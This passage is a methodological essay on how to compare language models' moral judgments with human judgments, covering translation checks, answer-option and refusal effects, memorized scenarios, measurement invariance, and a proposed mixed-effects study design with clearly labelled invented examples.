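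Comparing several models on the same translation can narrow down the explanations, because every model receives the same text, including any translation errors. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, used Google Translate to put 144 scenarios about restricting rights into seven other languages. On a scale from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), the averages for the Zulu versions ranged from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Differences between the models must contribute to a range that wide. Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and this shared shift could come from the translations or a language effect.

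In the open-ended part of that study, Samway and colleagues also translated the models' answers back into English before another model rated them, so errors in translating either the prompts or the answers could affect the scores.

Researchers can also use the comprehension checks for difficult scenarios, such as asking who dies under each option, by running them in every language. If a model does equally well on these checks in two languages, weaker comprehension is unlikely to explain a difference in its moral answers.

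### Separating the story's language from the reasoning's

When models reason before they answer, they usually reason in Chinese about a Chinese story and in English about an English one, so an ordinary comparison changes both the language of the story and the language of the reasoning. Li, Kang and De Bie varied the two separately.

The researchers used 847 English posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and 1,048 scenarios of Chinese origin, which they rewrote in the same first-person style. Language models translated each set into the other language. The tested models then judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. To control which language a model reasoned in, the researchers told it, for example, that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese.

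Nine models completed all four combinations. For Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, the shares of authors judged to be in the wrong on the English posts were:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

The effect of the story's language is the average change down the columns, and the effect of the reasoning's language is the average change across the rows:

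- story: (2.5 + 2.8)/2 ≈ 2.7 points
- reasoning: (21.2 + 26.5)/2 ≈ 23.9 points

Ernie is an extreme case. Li and colleagues report that, on the English posts, the language of the reasoning had an average effect of 7.2 points across the nine models, and the story's language had an average effect of 3.5. On the Chinese scenarios, the averages were 6.9 and 3.3 points.

The verdict rates in the paper's appendix give different averages: 11.3 and 7.2 points for the English posts, and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese scenarios. Some of the printed rates may be wrong. Grok's share on the English stories changes by 19 points with the language of the reasoning, but the paper reports that only 12% of its verdicts changed, which is impossible if both figures cover the same stories. The language of the reasoning has the larger average effect in every version of the numbers, but the claim that it is twice as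 large is less certain.

Even that result applies only to overall severity. On the English posts, changing the language of either the story or the reasoning reversed about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese scenarios, changing the story's language reversed about 16%, and changing the reasoning's language about 13%. Changing the story's language made some verdicts harsher and others more lenient, so its effects on overall severity largely cancelled out. Switching to Chinese reasoning mostly made verdicts more lenient. Researchers studying individual dilemmas therefore can't treat the story's language as the minor factor.

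Telling a model that it is a native Chinese speaker also gives it a role, which could change its answers apart from any effect of the language. Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English about the Chinese versions of stories of Chinese origin, yet it judged 43.6% of the authors to be in the wrong when given that instruction, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The language of its reasoning can't explain this difference.

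In a follow-up with 30 stories, Li and colleagues told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards they would use in English. This reduced the share of changed verdicts from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. With so few stories, the drops for Qwen and Claude probably come from one story each. An instruction that named only the language of the reasoning, without giving the model a nationality, would be a cleaner test.

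A model may also treat the language as information about where a story takes place. In one post, a couple showered together while staying with relatives, and the host asked them to stop. When the story and the model's reasoning were in English, a model blamed the host. In Chinese, it sided with the host and mentioned awkwardness about shared bathing "in Chinese family culture". The model seems to have assumed a Chinese household. If so, it could be applying the same principle in both languages, that guests should respect local customs. Stating the country in every version would remove this ambiguity.

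### What translation checks can establish

The usual checks detect different errors, and none of them alone can rule out a translation artifact.

In back-translation, researchers translate the foreign version back into English and compare it with the original. A clear mismatch reveals an error, though the error may be in the translation back into English. A good match is weaker evidence, because the second translation can undo a mistake in the first. For example, if "large man" is translated as a word for "fat man", that word may be translated back as "large man". Samway and colleagues found high similarity overall with this method but advise extra caution about Zulu.

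Embedding similarity is a language model's estimate of how close two texts are in meaning. It can find badly wrong translations among thousands of items, but it doesn't measure moral force. In Li and colleagues' examples, a harmless translation of "frenemy" into a fitting Chinese equivalent, literally "plastic sister", scored only 0.43. The sentence about the sister-in-law scored higher, at 0.54, even though its translation adds a criticism.

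Bilingual reviewers can notice such differences if researchers ask about them. Two of the paper's authors, both native Chinese speakers, checked a random sample and confirmed that the translations kept the meaning and moral framing. Independent reviewers would be better, especially if they didn't know how the models had answered. Researchers could also ask them a more specific question, such as which version makes the dilemma's author look worse.

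Repeating an experiment with a second translator shows whether the result depends on one translation system. Li and colleagues repeated theirs on the English posts with Google Translate and eight models. The language of the reasoning had an average effect of 7.8 points and the language of the story 3.4, both close to the original figures. Most of the difference between the two effects came from Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. Four other models were about equally sensitive to both languages, and Claude was slightly more sensitive to the language of the story.

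Another result was weaker with the new translations. With the original translations, models were 5.6 points more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. With Google Translate, the difference was 2.6 points. This drop could be due to chance because there were so few models, but the original translations could also have caused a sizeable part of the 5.6-point difference. Agreement between two translators doesn't prove accuracy either, since both can make the same error.

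Two translations into the same language provide a baseline for judging the effect of language. If a model changes 20% of its verdicts between English and Chinese, but also 15% between two Chinese versions of the same stories, most of the apparent effect of language could be ordinary variation between translations.

Using source texts from both languages addresses another problem. If all the stories were originally English, every Chinese story is also a translation, and translated text can have its own style. Let L be the effect of Chinese compared with English, and T the effect of reading a translation instead of an original. The difference between the Chinese and English results is then

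- L + T for stories of English origin
- L − T for stories of Chinese origin.

Across all 13 models in Li and colleagues' study, the published verdict rates give a difference between Chinese and English of −5.8 points for the English posts and −3.7 for the Chinese scenarios. Solving for the two effects gives a language effect (L) of about −4.8 points and a translation effect (T) of about −1.1. The models were more lenient in Chinese whether the Chinese text was the original or a translation, which is good evidence that translation alone doesn't explain the shift. The calculation assumes that each effect is the same size in both sets, which also differ in topic and source.

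Li and colleagues offer a different argument against translation artifacts. They report that translation shifted the stories' moral content by less than 0.025 on a scale called Cohen's d, while the effects they observed were larger than 1.6. Cohen's d is a difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. These two values describe different things:

| Value of d | What it compares |
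|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | Ratings of moral themes, such as harm and loyalty, in the original and translated stories |
| Above 1.6 | How often models and people judge the author to be in the wrong |
| −0.64 | Models' verdicts in English and in Chinese |

The value above 1.6 is the model-human gap, and part of that gap exists when everything is in English. The language shift is smaller, at −0.64, but it still isn't directly comparable with 0.025, because it describes verdicts that vary between models, while 0.025 describes ratings that vary between stories.

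Individual ratings can also change a lot in both directions even when the average shift is near zero. In one scenario about an administrator who deleted controversial posts, the rating for equality moved from −2 to +2, the full range of the scale. To test whether translation affects verdicts, researchers could check whether verdicts change more often on the scenarios whose ratings changed most.

### Choosing the human comparison group

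People's moral judgments can also depend on the language they are using. People who read a dilemma in a foreign language often make more utilitarian choices, such as accepting one death to prevent several. Psychologists call this the foreign-language effect, for which Li and colleagues cite Costa and colleagues' *Your morals depend on language* (2014) and several later studies. These include a 2022 meta-analysis by Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, *Not all bilinguals are the same*, whose title suggests that the effect may vary between groups.

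Li and colleagues compare this effect with their models' leniency in Chinese, but accepting a sacrifice in a trolley problem is different from blaming fewer people in family quarrels. It is also unclear what would count as a foreign language for a model trained on many languages.

The effect still creates a problem for the human side of a comparison. If researchers compare native English speakers with native Chinese speakers, the two groups differ in both language and population. If they give bilingual people one version each at random, the population stays the same, but one version may be in a foreign language. They can separate these factors by recruiting bilinguals with each native language and randomly assigning the version they read. Suppose the choice shares for diverting the trolley are:

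| | English version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 60% | 66% |
| Native Chinese speakers | 54% | 50% |

Reading in the foreign language raises the share by 6 points in the first group and by 4 in the second. If the effects add up, the foreign-language effect is 5 points, the Chinese version adds 1 point, and native Chinese speakers are 11 points less willing to divert. Testing each group only in its native language would give 60% and 50%, and those results wouldn't show how much of the 10-point difference came from language.

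The right comparison group depends on the claim. To find out whether a model's answers in Chinese match those of native Chinese speakers, researchers should compare them with answers from native speakers who read the same Chinese text. Testing whether language changes a model's answers more than it changes people's requires bilinguals, randomly assigned to the same language versions the model received, so that researchers can compare the size of the two shifts.

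## Whether people and models take the same test

People and a model can read the same words in the same language and still take different tests. Someone who dislikes both answers to a forced choice will often pick one anyway, while a model may refuse. The dilemma may also appear in the model's training text, along with articles about how people answer it. And a response that reveals a moral attitude in people may reflect something else in a model, such as a trained tendency to avoid endorsing harm.

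### How answer options create a preference

Bigman and Gray tested how far the Moral Machine's results depended on offering only two options. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the US and the UK to one of two forms of a question about self-driving cars. One form made people choose which of two groups, such as men or women, the car should kill to save the other. The other form added the option of treating both groups' lives equally.

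When people had only two options, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. People were randomly assigned to the two versions, so most of those who saved the women would probably have chosen equal treatment if they could. A forced choice shows which option people pick when they have to, but not whether they consider the options equal, so the 87.7% is not good evidence of a strong preference for women.

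The size of a preference measured by forced choice also depends on what else varies between the options. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, which varied several attributes at once, people spared women in about 55% of choices. Bigman and Gray varied gender alone, so even a slight preference could decide almost every answer.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their reply to Bigman and Gray, objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. One could describe the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had used a blunter description, in which the car decides who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. On half the questions, the share of people choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, though the second study also used a different sample.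 Even so, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender.

Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who set a slider for each attribute after judging their dilemmas. The slider's unlabelled midpoint meant equal treatment. It was the most common setting for gender, fitness, social status and two other attributes, but not for species, number of lives, age or whether people were crossing legally. The age result conflicts with Bigman and Gray's main study, in which about 80% of people wanted equal treatment. Each slider started near an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the settings towards those choices.

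"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous, as Paulo and Bigman later argued. It could mean drawing lots, following a rule that ignores age, or ensuring that both groups die equally often over many accidents. Paulo and Bigman propose asking about impartiality instead.

Suppose researchers give both forms of the gender question to two models, with these invented results:

| | People | Model A | Model B |
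|---|---|---|---|
| Saves women, two options | 87.7% | 50% | 90% |
| Chooses equal treatment, three options | 97.9% | 100% | 5% |

With two options, Model A seems far from people and Model B seems very close. Adding a third option reverses this, so that Model A agrees with almost everyone and Model B with almost no one. The kidney study is a real example of an extra option revealing a difference, since people often chose to flip a coin and models rarely did.

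The right form depends on the claim. The two-option form suits claims about what people and models would do when they must choose. To claim that a model values women's lives more than people do, researchers also need to offer both groups the third option, in the same words.

### What refusals do to a score

A refusal works like an extra answer option that people usually don't have. Researchers often drop refusals from the analysis, which is harmless only if the refused questions resemble the ones the model answered.

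Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions about saving several people at the cost of one. In half of them, saving the several means killing the one directly. In the other half, it means diverting a threat. The model refuses 20% of all questions, and every refusal is on direct killing:

| | Direct killing | Diverting a threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Refusals | 200 | 0 | 200 |
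| Answers | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Answers that save the several | 60 (20%) | 400 (80%) | 460 |

If 52% of people's answers save the several, the researchers can report three different gaps from these data:

- Dropping the refusals gives the model a choice share of 460/800 = 57.5%, which is 5.5 points above people.
- Counting refusals as choices against saving the several gives 460/1,000 = 46%, which is 6 points below people.
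- Averaging the two kinds of question equally gives (20% + 80%)/2 = 50%, which is 2 points below people.

The last method restores the original mix of questions, but it assumes that the model would have answered the questions it refused the same way it answered the others about direct killing. This assumption could be wrong, because the model may have refused the most gruesome questions.

Without that assumption, the data give only a range. If r is the refusal rate and s the choice share among the answers, the share without refusals must lie between

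(1 − r)s and (1 − r)s + r.

Here the range is 46% to 66%. Its width always equals the refusal rate, so with 20% refusals the direction of a small gap remains unknown.

Researchers can instead ask again when a model declines to choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas from earlier human studies. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, they sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose from the available options. This fills in the missing answers, but it adds pressure that people in the original studies may not have faced. It would help to report these answers separately from those the models gave without a follow-up.

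Human data also have missing answers. Bigman and Gray excluded 647 of 2,999 people (22%) from their main study for failing at least one attention check. They had planned these exclusions in advance, and the exclusions probably improved the data. But comparing only attentive people with all of a model's runs, including those in which it misread the question, is uneven in the same way as dropping only the model's refusals.

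### Dilemmas the model may have read before

Earlier research had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this agreement depended on familiar wording. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios with small edits. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which the edit changed to "to shave him".

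The researchers randomly assigned 374 people in the US to rate either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and its fine-tuned version Centaur. These are four of the 30 pairs:

| Original / edited version | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
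| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Breaking / taking a wounded fighter's hand to get information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

Across all pairs, average ratings changed by 2.20 points for people, 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini did respond to some edits, and in the last row of the table its rating changed slightly more than people's.

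On the original scenarios, the four models' ratings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with people's. These correlations show only that the models could tell good acts from bad ones, because people rated every original as clearly good or clearly bad, with averages at least 1.96 points from zero. A respondent who gave all 16 good acts a 4 and all 14 bad acts a −4 would have a correlation of 0.99 with people's averages.

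For the edited versions, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. GPT-4o mini's was 0.53, so its ratings matched people's ratings of the edited versions about as well as people's ratings of the originals did (0.54). Llama and Centaur did a little better, at 0.64 and 0.61.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models respond to similar wording rather than similar meaning. Their results are good evidence of this for GPT-4o mini on these items, but weaker evidence that the model had memorized the scenarios. The researchers didn't check whether the scenarios were in the training text, and a model could miss a changed word even in a sentence it had not been trained on. GPT-4o mini might also have treated "shave" as a misprint, although the instructions said that surprising words were not errors.

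The edited sentences were harder for people too. Ratings of the beard scenario varied more after the edit (the standard deviation rose from 1.80 to 2.26), perhaps because some people imagined a barber and others a man held down against his will. Current models may also do much better, since all four models tested are from 2024 or earlier, or are based on one that is.

The experiment still matters for the model-human gap because it shows that models can closely match people on published scenarios but stop matching them when the content changes. A model's familiarity with a scenario can hide a difference from people as well as create one. For example, a model that has learned the usual answer to the trolley problem might match people on it but differ from them on a new dilemma with the same structure.

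Models can also be familiar with a questionnaire's purpose and scoring. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concerns such as care and fairness. These are some of the results, averaged over the questionnaires:

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
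|---|---|---|
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% correct | 79% correct |
| Name the trait that an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Choose the answer that gives a requested score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Han and colleagues describe all three as signs of contamination, meaning the questionnaires were in the training data. The keyword results support this for GPT-5. The other two could come from ordinary understanding, because a statement about protecting the weak is clearly about care. The researchers also asked the models to produce target scores, so the study doesn't show that models adjust their answers when nobody asks.

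Researchers can test how much familiarity matters by writing new dilemmas with the same structure as the published ones and giving both sets to people and the model. If the gap is similar on both sets, recall of the published dilemmas is unlikely to explain it. Researchers can also pair each dilemma with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and an equally small edit that changes it. A model that responds to the content should change its answer much more when the meaning changes.

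### When one item measures two things

Researchers often add up the answers to several statements and treat the total as a measure of a trait, such as willingness to harm one person for the greater good. To compare people and models on the trait, they need measurement invariance, the condition that the test relates to the trait in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't use human tests on models without showing this. They describe the answer to item i as

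Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Here ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, with 0 as the human average. The loading λᵢ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer when ξ is 0, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. Under full invariance, two respondents with the same ξ have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

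A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. That isn't enough to compare averages. If people and models have the same loading but different intercepts, the difference between their average answers is

(α for models − α for people) + λ(ξ for models − ξ for people).

Only the second part is a difference in the trait. The first is a difference in how the two groups respond to the item.

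An item has differential item functioning if respondents with the same level of the trait tend to answer it differently because of their group. Take a statement that innocent people must sometimes die so that more can live, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A model might have learned to disagree with any sentence that endorses killing, whatever it would choose in an actual dilemma. Or it might give a cautious middle answer almost regardless of the trait. The expected answers would then be, with invented numbers:

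| | ξ = −1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: 4 + 1ξ | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model with a lower intercept: 2.5 + 1ξ | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Model with a lower loading: 4 + 0.2ξ | 3.8 | 4 | 4.2 |

At a trait level of ξ = 0, the model with the lower intercept scores 1.5 points below people with the same trait level. The model with the lower loading scores the same as people at ξ = 0, but its answers would hardly change if its trait level changed.

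Analysts detect such an item by comparing respondents who gave similar answers to the other items. If a model answers three statements about sacrifice like an average person but scores 1.5 points lower on the fourth, the fourth probably works differently for it. This method needs some items that work alike in both groups. If training has lowered the model's answers to every statement that mentions killing, no comparison within the questionnaire can separate that habit from a real opposition to sacrifice. Researchers would need other evidence, such as the model's choices in dilemmas.

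### Tests of human questionnaires on models

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times and compared the item loadings with those from 470 people. One item is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). In GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. In earlier work, the same group created variation by assigning the model different personas or a random first answer, and invariance failed there too.

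The GPT-4 test has its own problem, because its loadings describe differences between repeated runs of one model, while human loadings describe differences between people. If a model always gave the same answers, nobody could estimate its loadings. The researchers had to leave out 18 items that GPT-4 answered identically every time. They also recorded refusals as "neutral", which adds variation unrelated to personality. The result is a good reason not to treat GPT-4's runs as a sample of human-like personalities, but it doesn't show what a single stable score for GPT-4 would mean.

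For moral attitudes, *Position* cites *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behavior in related tasks. For sexism, one task was writing reference letters for students. According to Sühr and colleagues, the rankings didn't support using the human tests on models. This comparison tests whether scores predict behavior, which is a separate question from whether loadings match.

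Scores can fail to predict behavior even when the questionnaire was written for models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five highly consistent scales. Contreras then asked 151 people to rate the models' responses to everyday requests. The average correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and the human ratings was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored as far less guarded than the average model on the questionnaire, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

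None of these scales measured moral values, and 25 models is a small sample. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model's agreement with a general moral statement predicts its choice in a dilemma. In the same study, the models' ranking on direct statements was unrelated to their ranking on short scenarios about the same habit.

It also shows why a high Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether a scale's items agree with each other, is no evidence of invariance. All five of Contreras's scales had an alpha of at least 0.93. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) makes a similar point about alpha and uses a more direct check. It estimates the items' properties from human answers, holds those properties fixed, and compares the models' answers with them. In principle this can work even for a single model, because it tests whether the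 model's pattern of answers is one a person could plausibly give.

### What the Greatest Good Benchmark compares

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, compared 15 models with people on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The scale has nine statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence, which is support for helping others as much as possible even at a cost to oneself. Four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, which is harm to some people for a greater good. The human averages come from an earlier study of 282 people:

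| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Most models accepted instrumental harm less than people did. Most also supported impartial beneficence more than people did, though some of the largest models did not. Marraffini and colleagues conclude that models have an "artificial" morality that matches neither that of ordinary people nor any major moral theory.

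The comparison doesn't test invariance. The researchers used a t-test, which shows whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, and reported no loadings, intercepts or checks for differential item functioning. GPT-4's 1.27-point gap on instrumental harm could mean that it opposes such harm more than people do, or that all four intercepts are lower because it avoids agreeing with harsh sentences. The benchmark can't separate these explanations. A model's 240 answers on instrumental harm also come from only four statements, so an oddity in one statement affects a quarter of the answers.

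Matching the human average wouldn't show much either. A model that picked numbers at random would average 4 on both scales. On instrumental harm, that is 0.69 points from the human average, closer than GPT-4. Marraffini and colleagues guarded against this by discarding five of their 30 measurements because the answers varied too much, but a model that consistently chose the neutral answer would pass this check.

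To check their results, they had GPT-4 write more statements and kept 90 after a review by three experts. In almost all their comparisons, the averages on the new and original statements differed by less than one point. One point is a wide margin, since some of the gaps between models and people are smaller. Nobody gave the new statements to people, so this check can't show whether those gaps stay the same.

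Researchers need measurement invariance to claim that GPT-4 has less of a trait that four statements measure in people, but not to report that GPT-4 agrees with those statements less than people do. They also need it to call a model "less utilitarian" because of its answers to the trolley problem.

### Identical prompts or balanced ones

To compare models with people directly, Barabadi and colleagues gave the models exactly the wording, options and rating scales that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had seen in earlier studies. They knew that models can favor an option because of its position or label, but kept the original format for the main analysis.

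It makes sense to give models the same question as people because the share of people who choose an answer applies only to the question they were asked. Any change made only for the model adds another possible cause of a gap. The options matter. In one study, where people could push a man off a footbridge, flip a switch or do nothing, 26.9% chose to push him. In a separate study that asked only whether to push him, 37% of people who read the question in Persian and 35% of those who read it in English said yes. A model given different options from people would be hard to compare with the participants in either study.

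But any effect of answer order remains when the prompts are identical. The paper describes extra tests with the options in a different order, but its results table instead reports the agreement between old and new versions of each model (82.4% for ChatGPT and 70.6% for Claude Sonnet), so readers can't tell how much the order mattered.

A single answer from a model also isn't comparable with the share of people who chose that answer, even if both read the same words. The paper's tables list one answer per model for the footbridge question, and both models answered "no". A model that said "yes" in 37% of runs, the same rate as the Persian readers, would still have a 63% chance of answering "no" when asked once.

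Marraffini and colleagues instead gave the models different instructions from the people they were compared with, who had seen only the original ones. They found that the scale's original instructions, which label only 1, 4 and 7, affected the models' answers. So they gave the models six versions that listed every option, including some with the scale reversed, and averaged the results. This reduces the effect of any one format on the models, but part of a gap between models and people could come from the changed wording.

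Researchers can avoid both problems by varying the form for both groups. Suppose an earlier study always listed "divert" first. New data with both orders give these invented choice shares for diverting:

| | "Divert" first | "Divert" second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| Model | 90% | 60% | 75% |

With identical prompts in the original order, the gap between the model and people is 90 − 64 = 26 points. Balancing the order only for the model gives 75 − 64 = 11 points, and balancing it for both gives 75 − 60 = 15 points. The balanced prompts include the original order, so the researchers can also report the direct comparison.

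Researchers who can't collect new human data can still calculate how much the missing forms might change the gap. Suppose other studies suggest that changing the order moves people's share by at most 10 points either way. The human average over both orders would then be within 5 points of the observed 64%, or between 59% and 69%. The model's balanced share of 75% would still be higher, by 6 to 16 points.

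## A comparison that combines the controls

Each control removes one explanation for a gap between models and people, so researchers who use only one can still mistake something else for a difference in values. The design described here combines the controls to test whether a model and people lean different ways on moral dilemmas in one language.

### Choosing the dilemmas

Researchers start with about 60 candidate dilemmas and ask a pilot group of people to rate both courses of action in each. They then pick 20 that range from clear cases to near ties. They should make this selection without looking at any model's answers, because picking dilemmas on which a model had surprised them would produce a large gap even if the model agreed with people almost everywhere else.

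About half the dilemmas should be new, in case the model's agreement with people depends on familiar wording, as Schröder and colleagues suspected. Researchers should also report how many dilemmas are close calls, since format biases are largest there. Sauter and Schirmer measure this with boundary mass, the proportion of scenarios on which a model's choice share is within a set distance of 50%. Researchers can calculate boundary mass for people in the same way.

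The researchers prepare five checked paraphrases of each dilemma in advance. Each paraphrase appears in both answer orders and both question directions, which gives 20 forms per dilemma.

### Collecting the answers

In this design, 2,000 people each judge ten randomly chosen dilemmas in random order, with each dilemma in one randomly chosen form. The model then answers the same 2,000 questionnaires, each in a separate conversation, so it sees the same forms in the same order as the people did. Each dilemma gets 1,000 answers from people and 1,000 from the model.

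The researchers should call the model directly, because Claude's command-line program, in its default setup, adds a system prompt of 17,766 characters about software engineering, according to Huang. They should also keep the default temperature, because lowering it can exaggerate differences between questions. At a temperature of zero, a model that would otherwise choose an answer 55% of the time chooses it every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test where a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

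The design has four further parts:

- After the last dilemma, both groups answer questions about who would have died under each option. Two extra items, in which one option is better in every respect, show how often respondents answer at random.
- Another 400 people and 400 model runs rate each course of action from 0 to 10 instead of choosing.
- Some of the original people answer the same questions again two weeks later, which helps to separate noise from lasting disagreement.
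- The researchers record refusals separately from answers that their software couldn't read.

Dropping answers that software can't read can affect the results a good deal. Huang's software failed to read 2,400 of the 6,912 yes/no answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with maximum reasoning. All but one were ordinary answers that the model had put in bold with a period. The failures were more common on dilemmas near a tie, so dropping them would have changed the mix of dilemmas.

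Refusals can also depend on a model's settings. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 refused none of 480 rating questions about the two vet dilemmas. With reasoning off or on low, it refused at least 471 of them.

### The regression model

A mixed-effects logistic model can jointly estimate the influences on the answers. It predicts the log-odds of choosing the greater-good course from fixed effects, which are constant across the data, and random effects, which vary between dilemmas, paraphrases or respondents.

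Let G be 0 for people and 1 for the model. Let O be ½ if the greater-good answer comes first and −½ if it comes second. Let Q be ½ if "yes" stands for the greater-good course and −½ if "no" does. Then

log-odds = [a + G(δ + v) + (β₁ + γ₁G)O + (β₂ + γ₂G)Q + w + r] / s.

| Term | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| a (one per dilemma) | People's leaning on the dilemma | Which way do people lean, and how strongly? |
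| δ | The model's average shift from people's leaning | Does the model favor the greater good more in general? |
| v (one per dilemma) | The model's further shift on one dilemma | On which dilemmas does the model depart from people? |
| β₁, β₂ | Effects of answer order and question direction on people | How much does the form move people? |
| γ₁, γ₂ | The model's form effects minus people's | Does the form move the model more? |
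| w (one per paraphrase and group) | Effect of one paraphrase on one group | How much does the gap depend on wording? |
| r (one per person or conversation) | One respondent's general leaning | Do a respondent's answers go together? |
| s (one per group) | Choice noise | Does one group follow its leanings more closely? |

The data determine only the ratio of the two noise scales, so the researchers set s to 1 for people. An s of 0.5 for the model would then mean half as much noise as for people.

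The terms v and s can explain some of the same differences. If v could take any value for each dilemma, no data could show that the groups differ in noise. The analysis must therefore assume that v is unrelated to people's leaning and is near zero for most dilemmas. It should also allow for a few large values of v, which would otherwise distort s and δ. Standard mixed-model software can't estimate s alongside the other terms, but general-purpose Bayesian software can.

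Leaving out v and keeping only a general difference between the groups is risky. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of AI grading of short answers, found that simpler models of this kind could give overconfident results because they treated real differences between items as random noise. If some of the 20 dilemmas are variants of the same story, the analysis also needs a term for each story. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that a term for a group of related questions can't replace the term for each question.

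The γ terms directly test whether form affects the model more than it affects people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), presentation order had a significant effect on the judgments of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o but not on people's. Such separate tests don't by themselves show that the groups differ, although the effects in the two models were large. These effects also varied greatly with the profession in the scenario, so with enough data researchers should let the form effects vary between dilemmas too.

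### A worked example

Suppose the study gives these invented choice shares for the greater-good course, averaged over the 20 dilemmas:

| Form | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" means the greater good, listed first | 60% | 85% |
| "Yes" means the greater good, listed second | 60% | 65% |
| "No" means the greater good, listed first | 61% | 75% |
| "No" means the greater good, listed second | 59% | 55% |
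| Average | 60% | 70% |

A study that used only the first form would report a gap of 25 points. Averaging the first two rows balances the answer order and lowers the model's share to 75%. Averaging all four rows also balances the direction of the question and lowers it to 70%. People's average stays at 60%, so 15 of the 25 points came from the form of the question.

The next step is to compare the balanced shares dilemma by dilemma. The third column of the table shows the share the model would have with people's leanings and half their noise. Halving the noise doubles the log-odds, so a share of 80%, which has log-odds of 1.39, becomes 94%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the invented data match this prediction exactly on 17 dilemmas.

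| Dilemmas | People | Model, predicted | Model, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 30% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| Dilemma A | 35% | 22% | 75% |
| Dilemma B | 35% | 22% | 80% |
| Dilemma C | 40% | 31% | 77% |

On the 17 dilemmas, the choices give no evidence that the model has different priorities.

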